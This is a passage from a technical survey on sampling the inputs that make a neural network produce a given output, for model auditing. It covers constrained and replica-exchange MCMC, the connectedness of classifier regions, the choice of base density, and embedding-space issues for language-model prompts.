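4. Accept or reject by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with a factor for how much the projection stretches or squeezes volume.

The method has no momentum, so it lacks the long moves that make HMC attractive. Its printed algorithm also omits the check, required in constrained HMC, that the reverse move leads back to the start.

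The sampler requires a regularity condition at every point on the surface. At a corner, the Jacobians from all sides and all their weighted averages must each have full row rank. At (0.5, 0) in the relu example, the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weighted averages all have the form (1, t), which is never zero, so the condition holds. The function relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals |x|, fails the condition at x = 0 because its slopes of −1 and 1 average to zero.

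Lau and Choi exclude large relu networks for a reason that has little bearing on an auditor's problem. They consider the map from training data to fitted parameters, which loses rank because many parameter settings give the same network. An auditor holds the parameters fixed and varies the input. In that case, the earlier count of linear pieces shows that, for a single score from a relu network, the rank condition can fail at only finitely many values of that score.

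Computing time is a bigger obstacle. In the Lasso tests, the time per step grew as the cube of the number of data points, which corresponds to the number of inputs in an audit. The largest test had 1,000 data points. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so at this rate each step would take more than three million times as long as in that test. An implementation that exploited the single output might avoid this.

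A sampler can also avoid corners by staying near the surface instead of on it. In *Low Dimensional Sampling under Reconstructed Constraints*, Banerjee and Bhattacharyya (2026) rebuild a constraint known only from a cloud of points as a rough set that may have corners. They then run a random walk with a penalty for distance from this set. Unlike the theorem of Brubaker and colleagues, their result bounds the error after a finite number of steps, but the bound is far too weak for images. The guaranteed rate of convergence is below 2⁻ᴰ per step for D inputs, whatever the step size, so the guarantee would require more than 10²³⁶ steps for 784 pixels. The walk may converge much faster than this. The proof also still assumes that the true surface behind the points is smooth and connected.

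### Two parts that no walk can join

Wang and Han illustrate disconnection with the equation q² = 1. The function is smooth, and its derivative 2q is nonzero at both solutions, so the smoothness and rank conditions hold. But the only solutions are 1 and −1, so a walk that must stay on the solution set can't get from one to the other. They point out that, in general, there is no simple test of whether a surface is connected and no way to count its parts in advance.

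If a chain cannot leave one part of the preimage, its samples give no sign of the problem. Suppose a preimage has two parts, with 90 per cent and 10 per cent of the probability. A feature of the inputs, such as a measure of brightness, averages 0 in the large part and 5 in the small part, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, so the true average is 0.5. If an attack finds an input in the small part and four chains start there, 1,000 effectively independent samples will give an average of about 5 with a standard error of 0.03, which is more than 140 standard errors from the true average.

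The usual convergence diagnostic, R̂, is close to 1 when the chains agree, as all four do here, so it would not reveal that the map lacks nine tenths of the preimage. The acceptance rate and the correlation between successive samples would also look normal, and every sample would produce the right output.

Scattered starting points help only partly. Suppose the large part holds 90 per cent of the mass and the small part 10 per cent. Even if starts fell in each part in proportion to its mass, four chains would all begin in the large part 66 per cent of the time, and it would take 29 starts to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching the small part at least once. Real starting points come from an attack or an equation solver, so how often they fall in each part depends on the search algorithm. If two chains land in each part, R̂ will be high, which shows that the chains disagree, but pooling their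 samples will give a 50:50 split instead of 90:10.

### Replica exchange with a relaxed chain

Wang and Han let the sampler leave the surface temporarily. One chain runs constrained HMC on the surface. A second, relaxed chain runs ordinary HMC in the surrounding space, with density proportional to

exp(−V(x) − |ξ(x)|²/ε),

where V defines the target density, ξ(x) is the difference between the actual and required outputs, and ε controls how far the chain may stray. For small ε, the relaxed chain spends most of its time in a thin tube around the surface. Every few iterations, the algorithm proposes a swap:

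1. Find the surface point nearest to the relaxed chain, and express the displacement from it as a multiple v of the gradient there (with several outputs, a combination of gradients).
2. Propose that nearest point as the constrained chain's new position.
3. Propose a new position for the relaxed chain by starting from the constrained chain's old position and adding v times the gradient there.
4. Check that a second swap would restore both old positions, and reject the proposal if it would not.
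5. Accept with a probability based on the ratio of the joint densities, corrected for the change in volume.

For q² = 1, suppose the constrained chain is at 1 and the relaxed chain is at −1.1. The nearest solution to −1.1 is −1, where the gradient of q² − 1 is −2, so v is 0.05. The swap moves the relaxed chain to 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.1 and the constrained chain to −1, so the constrained chain crosses the gap without leaving the solution set. If V is constant, the densities before and after are equal, so the algorithm always accepts the swap.

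The relaxed chain has to cross the gap itself. With constant V, its density halfway between the solutions is e^(−1/ε) times the peak, which is 3.6 per cent for ε = 0.3 but only two parts in a billion for ε = 0.05. A large ε makes crossing easy, but it also takes the relaxed chain far from the surface, where swaps fail more often. For harder problems, Wang and Han therefore run several relaxed chains with increasing ε. Neighbouring chains exchange positions, and only the one with the smallest ε swaps with the constrained chain.

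The combined chain provably converges to the right distribution, even when the surface has several parts, if the constrained chain can explore each part and the relaxed chain can explore the whole space. The proof gives no rate of convergence. An approximation to the volume correction takes less computation but introduces an error of order √ε.

Another of their theorems states that the relaxed distribution approaches the constrained chain's target as ε shrinks. The calculation in the proof leaves the co-area weight as an extra factor, so the theorem holds only if that weight is constant. The swaps remain valid because the acceptance rule uses the actual densities. But the constrained chain does not apply the co-area weight automatically, so an auditor would have to include it in V.

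The experiments were small. On four separate ellipses in the plane, constrained HMC stayed on the ellipse where it began, while replica exchange visited all four. In an epidemic model with two virus strains, five unknown parameters had to reproduce four known quantities. The solutions formed two separate curves, related by swapping the strains, and the chain spent about equal time on each.

The third test was a molecule with three rigid bonds at fixed angles, described by nine coordinates. Its two mirror-image forms cannot rotate into each other. A ladder of four relaxed chains, with ε from 0.05 to 0.60, let the constrained chain cross between the two forms. One million iterations produced 4,735 effectively independent samples, or one for every 211 iterations.

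Wang and Han report that the two forms appeared in a ratio of 0.244, close to an exact value of 0.243. This agreement is doubtful evidence that the sampler is accurate, because the exact value depends on a determinant of 0.118 for the three bond vectors. The stated bond lengths and angles give a determinant of 0.770, for which the ratio should be about 0.0001. Either the experiment differed from its description or the sampler gave the wrong proportions. The reported crossings between the two forms are more convincing than the reported proportions.

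### Resampling towards neglected parts

Braun, Burghoff and Toussaint (2026), in *Manifold Sampling via Entropy Maximization*, avoid the need for a route between parts. Their method, MASEM, spreads many points over the surface and repeatedly copies those in sparsely covered areas. Entropy measures how evenly the points are spread, and it is highest when they cover the surface uniformly. The algorithm works as follows:

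1. Scatter points at random and project each one onto the surface.
2. Run an ordinary local sampler from every point.
3. Measure each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance means that the area has too few points.
4. Draw a new set of points from the old ones, with probability proportional to this distance raised to a power τ.
5. Return to the second step and repeat.

Suppose the larger of the two parts should hold 90 per cent of the points but starts with 10 per cent. With τ equal to half the dimension of the surface and a very large number of points, its share rises to 50 per cent after one round, then to 75, 84 and 87 per cent over the next three. Braun and colleagues prove that the error always shrinks geometrically in this idealised setting if the local sampler mixes perfectly within each part.

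The tests used 2,000 chains on each of five shapes in two or three dimensions. The table compares nonlinear hit-and-run, a local sampler, with and without resampling. The error is roughly the squared distance the samples would have to move to match a correct set of samples.

| Shape | Local sampler | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two connected disks | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Two separate disks | 1.98 | 0.01 |
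| Seven lobes | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Sine curve cut into pieces | 100.21 | 0.13 |
| Spiral cut into pieces | 6.08 | 0.08 |

MASEM also found more varied solutions in robotics problems with up to 18 variables, including paths through narrow gaps between obstacles that the plain local sampler missed.

Images would be much harder. The rate of correction depends on τ divided by the dimension of the surface. For 784 pixels and one fixed score, the surface has 783 dimensions. At τ = 0.3, which Braun and colleagues recommend as a general setting, halving the imbalance between two parts (on a logarithmic scale) would take about 1,800 rounds. A larger τ would be faster but would amplify errors in the density estimates, which are unreliable in high dimensions without an enormous number of points. MASEM also aims for a uniform distribution over the surface, without a base density or co-area weight, and it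 can't find a part that none of the initial points reached.

Replica exchange works with any smooth target density and can discover new parts of the set as it runs, but only if the relaxed chain can cross to them. MASEM doesn't need a chain that can cross between parts, but it must start with at least one point in each. Neither paper compares the two methods. None of these tests used a neural network, and neither did those of Lau and Choi. Graham and Storkey did run constrained HMC on a neural network to complete images of digits, but they were measuring the sampler's efficiency.

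### Connectedness in image classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that inputs with the same predicted label are usually connected. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) introduced an algorithm that searches for a path between two such images, starting with the straight line between them. If the line leaves the class, the algorithm moves the midpoint back into the class and repeats the search between that new point and each image. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this search connected images of the same class.

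*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined all the test images that a network correctly labelled as ships. It found that 89 per cent of the straight lines between pairs of images stayed within the class, and that a series of such lines connected every pair. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) also found connecting paths in every case it examined. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) found that the paths in trained networks were usually almost straight. This is encouraging for a sampler, because it suggests that not every connection is a long, winding path that a chain would rarely enter.

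Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, then looked for holes. They took four images with the same label, joined them in a loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class. Where part of the surface strayed, they divided it into smaller patches and pushed the stray points back. They filled all 6,000 loops across six ImageNet classifiers and all 2,000 loops in smaller trained networks. For networks with random weights, 643 of 1,520 loops remained unfilled when the procedure reached its limit. Training therefore seems to make the regions simpler, although Swaminathan and Akgün had to adjust the random networks' scores to get a usable variety of labels. They checked the surfaces only at sampled points, so they could have missed very small holes.

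Most of these paths and loops begin and end at ordinary images from a dataset. An isolated pocket of strange inputs would contain no such images, so these tests would miss it, although an auditor would particularly want to find it. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) did reach strange inputs, using an algorithm that starts from one image and moves towards an image of another class, always at right angles to the gradient so that the model's confidence in the original label hardly changes. It arrives at images that resemble the other class but keep the original label with high confidence. Confidence also stays high along the straight line back to the start. These failures are connected to ordinary images, but the algorithm could not have found isolated ones because its path starts at an ordinary image.

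All these results concern regions, and a region can be connected even when its border is not. If the harm score is 1 − q² and the threshold is 0, the unsafe region is the single interval from −1 to 1, but the inputs that score exactly 0 are two separate points, q = −1 and q = 1. In a classifier, a small pocket of another class can lie entirely inside a region, and the pocket's edge is then a separate piece of the region's border. These experiments would not detect the pocket, because paths and loops can both go round it.

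For a single score, the surface where the score equals c is connected if the inputs that score at least c form a connected set and the inputs that score at most c do too. This standard result in topology holds when the inputs range over the whole space or over a box, such as the valid pixel values. The q² example fails the condition because the inputs that score at most c form two separate pieces. The experiments tested only the first half of the condition, since they looked for paths within a class and not among all the inputs outside it.

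Some networks provably have connected surfaces. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) states a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues that each class region is connected if the layers never get wider from input to output, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) gives another proof that works backwards through the layers. Undoing the activation keeps a connected set connected, and so does undoing a full-rank linear map that does not increase the number of dimensions.

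This backward argument also covers exact outputs, because a single output vector is a connected set. If the activation is smooth and has a positive slope everywhere, the Jacobian has full row rank at every input. Such a network meets all three conditions from the start of this section, at least when inputs can take any real values. Limiting pixels to their valid range could still split the surface into disconnected pieces.

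The theorem does not cover common image classifiers. A relu doesn't qualify because it never outputs negative values, though the "leaky" version, which gives negative inputs a small positive slope, does. Many networks also widen after the input, as the convolutional network in the extension of PREMAP does.

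## Which inputs the map should count

How much time a sampler spends in each part of a preimage depends on the base density ρ, even if the sampler can reach every part, because the co-area weight only multiplies ρ. Researchers' choices of ρ differ greatly, so "a random sample of all the inputs that cause this failure" can mean very different things.

### One unsafe set under three densities

Take an image of two neighbouring pixels, with brightness running from −3 (black) through 0 (mid-grey) to 3 (white). Suppose a model fails on three kinds of image:

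- a sharp contrast, with the first pixel between 1 and 3 and the second between −3 and −1
- a faint edge, with the first pixel between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0
- a bright patch, with both pixels between 1 and 2

The first density is uniform. The second draws each pixel independently from a standard normal distribution, cut off at −3 and 3. The third is a crude model of natural images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to match, so it draws one number from the same distribution and gives both pixels that brightness. The table gives each kind's share of the failures.

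| Kind of failure | Uniform | Gaussian | Matching pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp contrast | 67% | 15% | 0% |
| Faint edge | 17% | 73% | 0% |
| Bright patch | 17% | 12% | 100% |

The most common failure differs under each of the three densities, although the model and its unsafe set stay the same. The total probability of failure changes little, from 17 to 16 to 14 per cent, so an auditor who compared only failure rates would miss the change. The zeros in the last column would remain however long the chain ran, because the third density cannot produce two unequal pixels.

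For larger images, the uniform density produces almost nothing but static. The average brightness of a 28-by-28 image with independent uniform pixels from 0 to 255 is 127.5, with a standard deviation of only 2.6. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the average is about 33, some 36 standard deviations lower, because most of each image is black. Independent Gaussian pixels also produce static, because they lack the relationships between pixels that make an image look natural.

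The uniform density is not neutral either. A typical screen emits light in proportion to the stored pixel value raised to a power of about 2.2, so half of the stored values give less than 22 per cent of full brightness. Images drawn uniformly by stored value are therefore darker than images drawn uniformly by emitted light.

### Counting every possible image equally

Liu, Li and colleagues nevertheless choose the uniform density in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2023), because they want to know how a network treats every input it could receive. They estimate how many possible images give each value of a classifier's output. Wang and Landau published an algorithm in 2001 for a similar problem in physics, counting the arrangements of a material that have a given energy.

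The difficulty is that some outputs are vastly more common than others, so an ordinary random walk never sees the rare ones. The Wang–Landau algorithm makes each output less attractive the more often the walk visits it:

1. Divide the outputs into bins, and give each bin an estimate S of the logarithm of its number of inputs. All the estimates start at zero.
2. Propose a change to the current input. If the reverse change is equally likely to be proposed, accept with probability min{1, exp(S of the current bin − S of the new bin)}.
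3. Add a fixed amount to S for the bin where the walk now stands, and add one to that bin's visit counter.
4. When the walk has visited all the bins about equally often, reset the counters, halve the fixed amount and continue.

The walk visits a bin with many inputs often, so the bin's S rises until the penalty balances its size. After that, the walk spends equal time in each bin, and differences in S give the ratios between bin sizes.

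A simple example is a model that counts the white pixels in a row of ten black-or-white pixels. Of the 1,024 possible images, one is all white and ten have nine white pixels. An unweighted walk spends 1/1,024 of its time on the all-white image. With correct estimates, the weighted walk always accepts a move from nine white pixels to ten, but accepts the reverse move only one time in ten. It then spends 1/11 of its time on each of the eleven possible outputs. Scaling the estimated sizes so that they add up to 1,024 gives the actual counts. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same method to a network's weights, counting the settings that give each level of accuracy.

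Random pixel changes are too slow for an image classifier, because they almost never turn static into anything with structure. Liu and colleagues use the gradient to pick changes that are likely to lead to a less crowded bin, and adjust the acceptance rule to match. On a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the original algorithm covered scores from about −55 to −53 in ten days and 60 million steps. The gradient version covered −55 to 18 within two rounds of the procedure.

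Liu and colleagues first checked their sampler on 5-by-5 black-and-white images, of which only 33.5 million exist. Its histogram almost exactly matched a full count. They then applied it to the zero-or-one classifier, which got 97.8 per cent of its test images right. A positive score means "one" and a negative score means "zero". The test images scored between −20 and 12, but the vast majority of possible images scored around −55, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ that the image is a one. People could not recognise these images. Most images with the scores that real digits receive were also unrecognisable, and the researchers found no recognisable digit in the hundreds of samples they inspected. As the score rose, more of the samples had black backgrounds, which suggests that the classifier relied more on the background than on the shape of the digit.

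Part of this result was inevitable, because nearly all possible images are static and a classifier with only two labels has to give static one of them. The extreme confidence was not inevitable, so it is more informative.

But the reported counts cannot all be right. Liu and colleagues state that images scoring 18 are rarer than those at the peak by a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰. There are only 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, so no two non-empty bins can differ by that much. The histogram had evidently not converged at that end. They acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence for the combined algorithm, and they draw no conclusions about the counts for a larger network, whose sampler was still converging. The match on the tiny images is good evidence that the method can work, but it does not show that the run on full-sized images was long enough.

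### Asking people to label the samples

A histogram of scores does not reveal how often the classifier is right. In a later study, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, therefore had people rate sampled images from 0 (not a one) to 1 (clearly a one). Let r(z) be the average rating in the bin with score z, and ρ(z) here the number of images in that bin. The precision above a threshold λ is the share of images scoring at least λ that really are ones:

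precision = Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), summed over z ≥ λ.

The largest bin can outweigh all the others. If 100 images score 12 and half of them are ones, while 10,000 images score 11 and none are, the precision for scores of 11 or more is 50/10,100, or 0.5 per cent. When bin sizes differ by factors of e¹⁰⁰ or more, the precision practically equals the rating of the largest bin above the threshold. Errors in the counts then have little effect on the precision, as long as the same bin remains the largest.

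The classifier from the first study had a test accuracy of 97.9 per cent but a precision of almost zero. A fully connected network with 99.95 per cent accuracy did better, but it tended to accept colour-inverted zeros as ones. A deeper residual network, trained on images with added noise, also reached 99.95 per cent accuracy. Its highest-scoring samples mostly looked like noisy images of the digit one, with average ratings from 0.83 to 0.90 in the top four bins. Training with noise did not reliably raise precision, since another convolutional network trained this way still had almost none. A classifier of aeroplanes and cars with 93 per cent test accuracy also had a precision near zero.

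Liu and colleagues needed only 40 to 50 ratings per bin for stable results, but that many ratings cannot show that a bin contains no recognisable images. If none of 50 independent samples is recognisable, up to about 6 per cent of the bin could still be, at 95 per cent confidence. They also tried to replace the human raters with a standard automatic measure of image quality, but it scored the first classifier's unrecognisable samples slightly better than the residual network's clear ones.

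### Solving for images directly

Unrecognisable images that a network classifies with confidence can be found without a long random walk. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) start from a chosen output and solve for an image that produces it. Their first method begins with a random image and improves it for up to 30 iterations with a standard equation solver that uses the Jacobian. It works on any differentiable network, and they applied it to two vision transformers that classified 95.7 and 99.8 per cent of validation digits correctly.

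Their second method works backwards through fully connected networks whose activation functions can be inverted. At each layer it finds one input that gives the required output, then adds a random vector that the layer ignores. For a layer that computes x₁ + x₂ and must output 1, the input it finds is (0.5, 0.5). The layer ignores any multiple of (1, −1), so (0.9, 0.1) and (3, −2) also give 1. A layer that turns 784 pixels into ten numbers ignores at least 774 independent directions, and training does nothing to make the network respond sensibly to images shifted along them.

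The solutions for a one-layer network looked somewhat like digits. Those for the two-layer and six-layer networks and for both transformers looked random. All the images that Pattichis and colleagues display gave the chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9 and every other digit at most 0.1. These images therefore lie in an unsafe region in the sense used here, although they need not match one exact output. Pattichis and colleagues describe the images as far from the training set, but they judge this only by eye.

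The paper also overstates its case in saying that the backward method can generate every image with the chosen output. Adding the same constant to all ten raw scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the paper's formula uses only one value of that constant. The method also discards some directions to keep the calculation stable. The solutions prove that such images exist, but their proportions are uninformative because the procedure has no stated target density.

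### Sampling from a model of natural images

Researchers who want to understand a model's mistakes usually want pictures they can recognise. When Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán explored a neuron's preimage, which they call its "inverse set", by optimising pixels directly, the results looked like noise. They instead optimised the inputs of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture. Once they had ten pictures in the chosen activation range, about 85 more gradient steps gave them another 490. The volcano neuron's pictures showed volcanoes at both low and high activation, but those at high activation had more lava and smoke. A search for the single image that activates the neuron most would not have revealed this difference.

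Bayes-TrEx, which Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, present as a tool for inspecting classifiers, adds an explicit target density. A latent vector z has a standard normal density, the generator g turns it into an image, and the classifier f returns its confidence in some class. To find images with confidence c, the method runs MCMC on

π(z) ∝ exp(−|z|²/2) × exp(−(f(g(z)) − c)²/(2σ²)).

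The first factor gives more weight to images that the generator commonly produces, and the second to images whose confidence is close to the target. All the experiments set σ = 0.05, so missing the target by 0.1 reduces an image's weight to 14 per cent. A soft penalty like this forces ordinary HMC to take small steps when the valley is narrow. HMC was still practical here, at about 1.2 seconds per step for digits, because the tolerance is fairly loose and the latent space is small, with five dimensions in the version that Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) first released. They used a random walk for rendered scenes, where gradients were unavailable.

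One experiment looked for confident mistakes by preventing the generator from producing the target class. A classifier of rendered scenes was 97.1 per cent confident that a picture of cubes and cylinders contained a sphere. When Booth and colleagues removed one small red cylinder, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1 per cent. Digit classifiers mistook some thin eights for ones, and a clothing classifier mistook chunky shoes for bags. A developer could act on these patterns, for instance by adding such images to the training data.

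The test sets were a poor source of comparable examples. Of 10,000 test digits, 84 were counted as confident errors, but 60 of those were mislabelled, leaving 24 real mistakes. Only 12 test digits were ambiguous between two classes, and they covered 10 of the 45 pairs of digits, while Bayes-TrEx found ambiguous images for 38 pairs. It also found that a classifier trained without pictures of bags confidently classified some bags as ankle boots, an error that did not occur in the test set.

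Another result, Booth and colleagues' conclusion that adapting a classifier to handwriting made it overconfident, is weaker than it looks. The original classifier, trained on photographs of house numbers, got 61 per cent of handwritten digits right, and the adapted version got 71 per cent. On generated images about which each classifier was highly confident, the original got 80 per cent right and the adapted one 72 per cent. But they labelled only 100 images for each classifier, and even if all the images were independent, the eight-point gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The failures on individual digits are more persuasive, because the adapted classifier was wrong about all ten images that it confidently called ones.

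Booth and colleagues' results depended strongly on the choice of generator. The ambiguous images came from a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images and tends to blur them. A generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, produces sharper pictures and yielded very few ambiguous ones. To test whether the sampler was at fault, they deliberately trained a classifier to be undecided. Sampling from the sharper generator then succeeded for all ten pairs they tried, so they concluded that the original classifier is rarely undecided about sharp images. The preimage of "undecided" therefore looks well populated under one model of handwritten digits and almost empty under another.

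Changing the density does not always matter this much. In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on simple drawings of houses and rockets, then added random circles to the drawings. Average confidence fell by 1.6 per cent for the sampled rockets and rose by 1.1 per cent for the houses, and accuracy on both stayed the same.

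The generator limits which images the method can find. Its five latent numbers can describe at most a five-dimensional set of images, but the images with a given digit classification can vary in hundreds of directions. Nearly all of the preimage is therefore out of reach, like the first two kinds of failure in the two-pixel example. Booth and colleagues also had no measure of how much of the preimage their samples covered, and chose when to stop the chains by rule of thumb.

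### Attackers and noise

An attacker does not draw inputs from the natural distribution, so a map that leaves out unnatural-looking inputs would miss ones an attacker might use. Liu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets a pattern deliberately placed on a stop sign. The pattern may look like noise to people, and a generator of ordinary street scenes would almost never produce it. Similarly, unreadable strings of tokens called pseudoprompts can make language models produce a chosen answer.

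But the uniform density does not describe attackers either, because most of them start from an ordinary image. If an attacker may shift each of 784 pixels by up to 8 grey levels, each pixel can take at most 17 of its 256 values. The altered versions of any one image make up less than 10⁻⁹²⁰ of all possible images, and the altered versions of all 70,000 MNIST digits together make up less than 10⁻⁹¹⁸. A uniform sampler would practically never return one, and would instead fill the map with random noise that no user would send and that an attacker would have little reason to prefer.

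Liu, Li and colleagues, who had argued for counting every input equally, later narrowed the input space in *Model-diff* (2024), which compares two language models. Most token sequences are random and useless for analysis, so they keep only those that are fairly predictable to a model. They also avoid favouring the most predictable sequences, which tend to be repetitive text that people cannot understand. Every sequence within the chosen range still counts equally, so the range now serves as a base density.

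An auditor can combine the two approaches in a density for attacks by drawing a natural image and then a random change the attacker could make to it. Webb and colleagues did something close to this around individual photographs, but random draws still understate what a deliberate search can find. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the auditor needs proof that the unsafe set is empty, and how the inputs are weighted no longer matters.

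When the weights do matter, an auditor can sometimes convert one map into another by reweighting the samples, as in importance sampling. In the two-pixel example, this turns the uniform column into the Gaussian one. It cannot turn the matching-pixels column into either, because reweighting cannot add images that are missing from the samples. With hundreds of pixels, even a valid conversion would usually put nearly all the weight on a few samples, so the auditor would have to run a separate chain for each density.

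## Why text inputs do not form a smooth surface

Constrained HMC must be able to change its inputs by very small amounts. Text doesn't allow this, because no word is 1 per cent of the way from "apple" to "banana". A language model converts text into vectors of continuous numbers before processing it, so a chain could move through those vectors instead. In many models the output varies smoothly as the vectors change, and the vectors that share an output can form a smooth surface. But real prompts correspond to only a finite number of points in that space, and a surface defined by an exact output will usually contain none of them. Researchers have also asked a separate question, whether the points themselves look like samples from some smooth surface.

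### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Many common words are single tokens, usually including the space before the word. Other tokens are fragments such as "aunder", which can complete "launder".

The model then looks up the embedding of each token, which in the smallest version of GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens becomes one point in a space of 15,360 dimensions. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic, which also works on vectors that belong to no token. Engineers use this in soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that an optimiser has adjusted freely to make a model do some task.

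Models often respond sensibly to vectors that lie between token embeddings, even though no user can send one as text. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, gave Llama 3 mixtures of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". Its answer to whether the mixture was red changed smoothly between yes and no as the proportions changed. The model treated every mixture as a fruit, and its most likely answer for the colour of some mixtures was green.

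### The surface in embedding space

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer is a real-analytic function of its input embeddings if its activation functions are real-analytic. Such a function equals a convergent power series near every point, so it has derivatives of every order. They proved this component by component. Attention uses exponentials and division by a positive sum, and normalisation uses the reciprocal of a square root that never reaches zero. These operations are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. All 18 model families they surveyed use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble a relu with the corner rounded off.

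Sard's theorem applies if the prompt's embeddings can vary continuously. For almost every value of a harm score that the model calculates directly from the prompt, such as the log-odds that the next token is "yes", the constraint surface in embedding space is either smooth or empty. With 20 GPT-2 tokens, the surface has 15,359 dimensions. As with other continuous inputs, it may still be in several pieces or bend sharply. But if the model always picks its most likely token, a score for a whole generated reply can jump, because the reply changes abruptly when a different token becomes the most likely.

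The survey also covers only the activation functions, and seven of its 18 entries, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models. In these, a router scores subnetworks called experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the output is smooth as long as the same experts stay active, but can jump when one expert replaces another.

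Suppose one expert returns x, another returns x + 0.5, and the router switches from the first to the second when y rises above zero. The inputs that produce an output of 1 then form two separate half-lines, x = 1 below the border at y = 0 and x = 0.5 above it. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that an input drifting at random will eventually reach such a border, so we could not rely on a long chain to avoid one. They also propose blending in experts whose scores are nearly high enough to be selected. This makes the output continuous, but an auditor who added it to an existing model would be examining a slightly different model.

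### A finite number of prompts

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible 20-token prompts. These prompts produce at most that many different scores, but a continuous range contains infinitely many values. If a target score is drawn at random from such a range, then with probability one no prompt produces it.

Suppose a model has five tokens whose embeddings are the single numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that it gives a two-token prompt (x, y) the score x² + 4y², the function from the earlier ellipse example. The 25 possible prompts have only eight different scores: 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 16, 17 and 20. In the continuous space, the inputs that score 4.5 form a smooth ellipse, but none of the 25 prompts lies on it. Four prompts lie on the ellipse for a score of 4, but a chain moving along that curve has zero probability of stopping exactly on one of them.

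The four prompts share a score only because the example is symmetrical. Exact ties are even rarer in a real transformer. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that if a model starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent for a finite number of steps, then with probability one no two prompts give the same internal state at the last token. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches in any of the models they tested. The closest pairs they looked at were nearly identical pieces of code that ended with different numbers of line breaks.

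If a harm score is a weighted sum of the numbers in that last state, with weights drawn from a continuous distribution, then different prompts almost surely also have different scores. The preimage of an exact score would then contain at most one prompt, and for nearly all scores it would be empty.

Computers round real numbers, so different prompts can have the same stored score. A 32-bit score can take at most about 4.3 billion values, so 10⁹⁴ prompts must average more than 10⁸⁴ per value. But these prompts match only because of rounding, which amounts to allowing a small tolerance.

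An explicit tolerance solves the problem of empty preimages. In the five-token example, eight prompts score within 0.5 of 4.5. If the scores of all 10⁹⁴ GPT-2 prompts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 2 × 10⁸⁵ of them would match a target to within 10⁻⁹, the precision that constrained HMC typically uses. A threshold also works, because the set of prompts that score at or above it is well defined without any surface. In the example, ten of the 25 prompts score 16 or more.

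The target distribution is also simpler. Each qualifying prompt's weight is proportional to its probability under the base density, with no co-area weight, because separate points have no thickness to correct for. Under a uniform base density, a correct sampler would visit each of the eight prompts near 4.5 one eighth of the time.

Even with a tolerance, the qualifying prompts are isolated points, so a chain that moves continuously through the space between them will almost never land on one. It has to either jump from token to token or convert the vectors it visits into tokens.

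### Rounding to the nearest token

The simplest conversion rounds each vector to the nearest token embedding. In the five-token example, the point (1.6, 0.6) lies on the ellipse for a score of 4, but it rounds to the prompt (2, 1), which scores 8. The point (1.2, 0.8) is also on the ellipse and rounds to (1, 1), which scores 5. If a sampler spread its points evenly along the ellipse, only about 45 per cent would round to a prompt that scores 4.

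Rounding also changes how often each prompt appears in the sample. That frequency depends on how much of the surface lies closer to the prompt than to any other, which may be unrelated to how likely a user is to type it. Even if an auditor discarded the rounded prompts that miss the target, the rest would not be a sample from the chosen base density.

In a real model, the vectors may be much further from any token than in this example. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) measured this distance for vectors produced by a speech adapter, a network that converts recorded speech into inputs for a language model. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A typical token had a similarity of 0.55 to 0.63 with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, while the adapter's vectors had a similarity of only 0.11 to 0.14. Vectors that don't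 have to match tokens can also be easy to find. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adjusted 20 such vectors at the end of a prompt to make a model answer in German. It reports success on 29 of 30 prompts with one small model and 28 of 30 with another, and concludes that the restriction to real tokens had been holding the search back.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that rounding often moved an optimised vector too far to keep its effect. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), however, a soft prompt for a model that handles images and text still beat the unprompted model on six of eight datasets after rounding replaced each vector with its nearest text token. Beating a baseline is a much looser requirement than keeping a score at a chosen value, so this result suggests that rounding is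 more likely to work for thresholds than for exact constraints.

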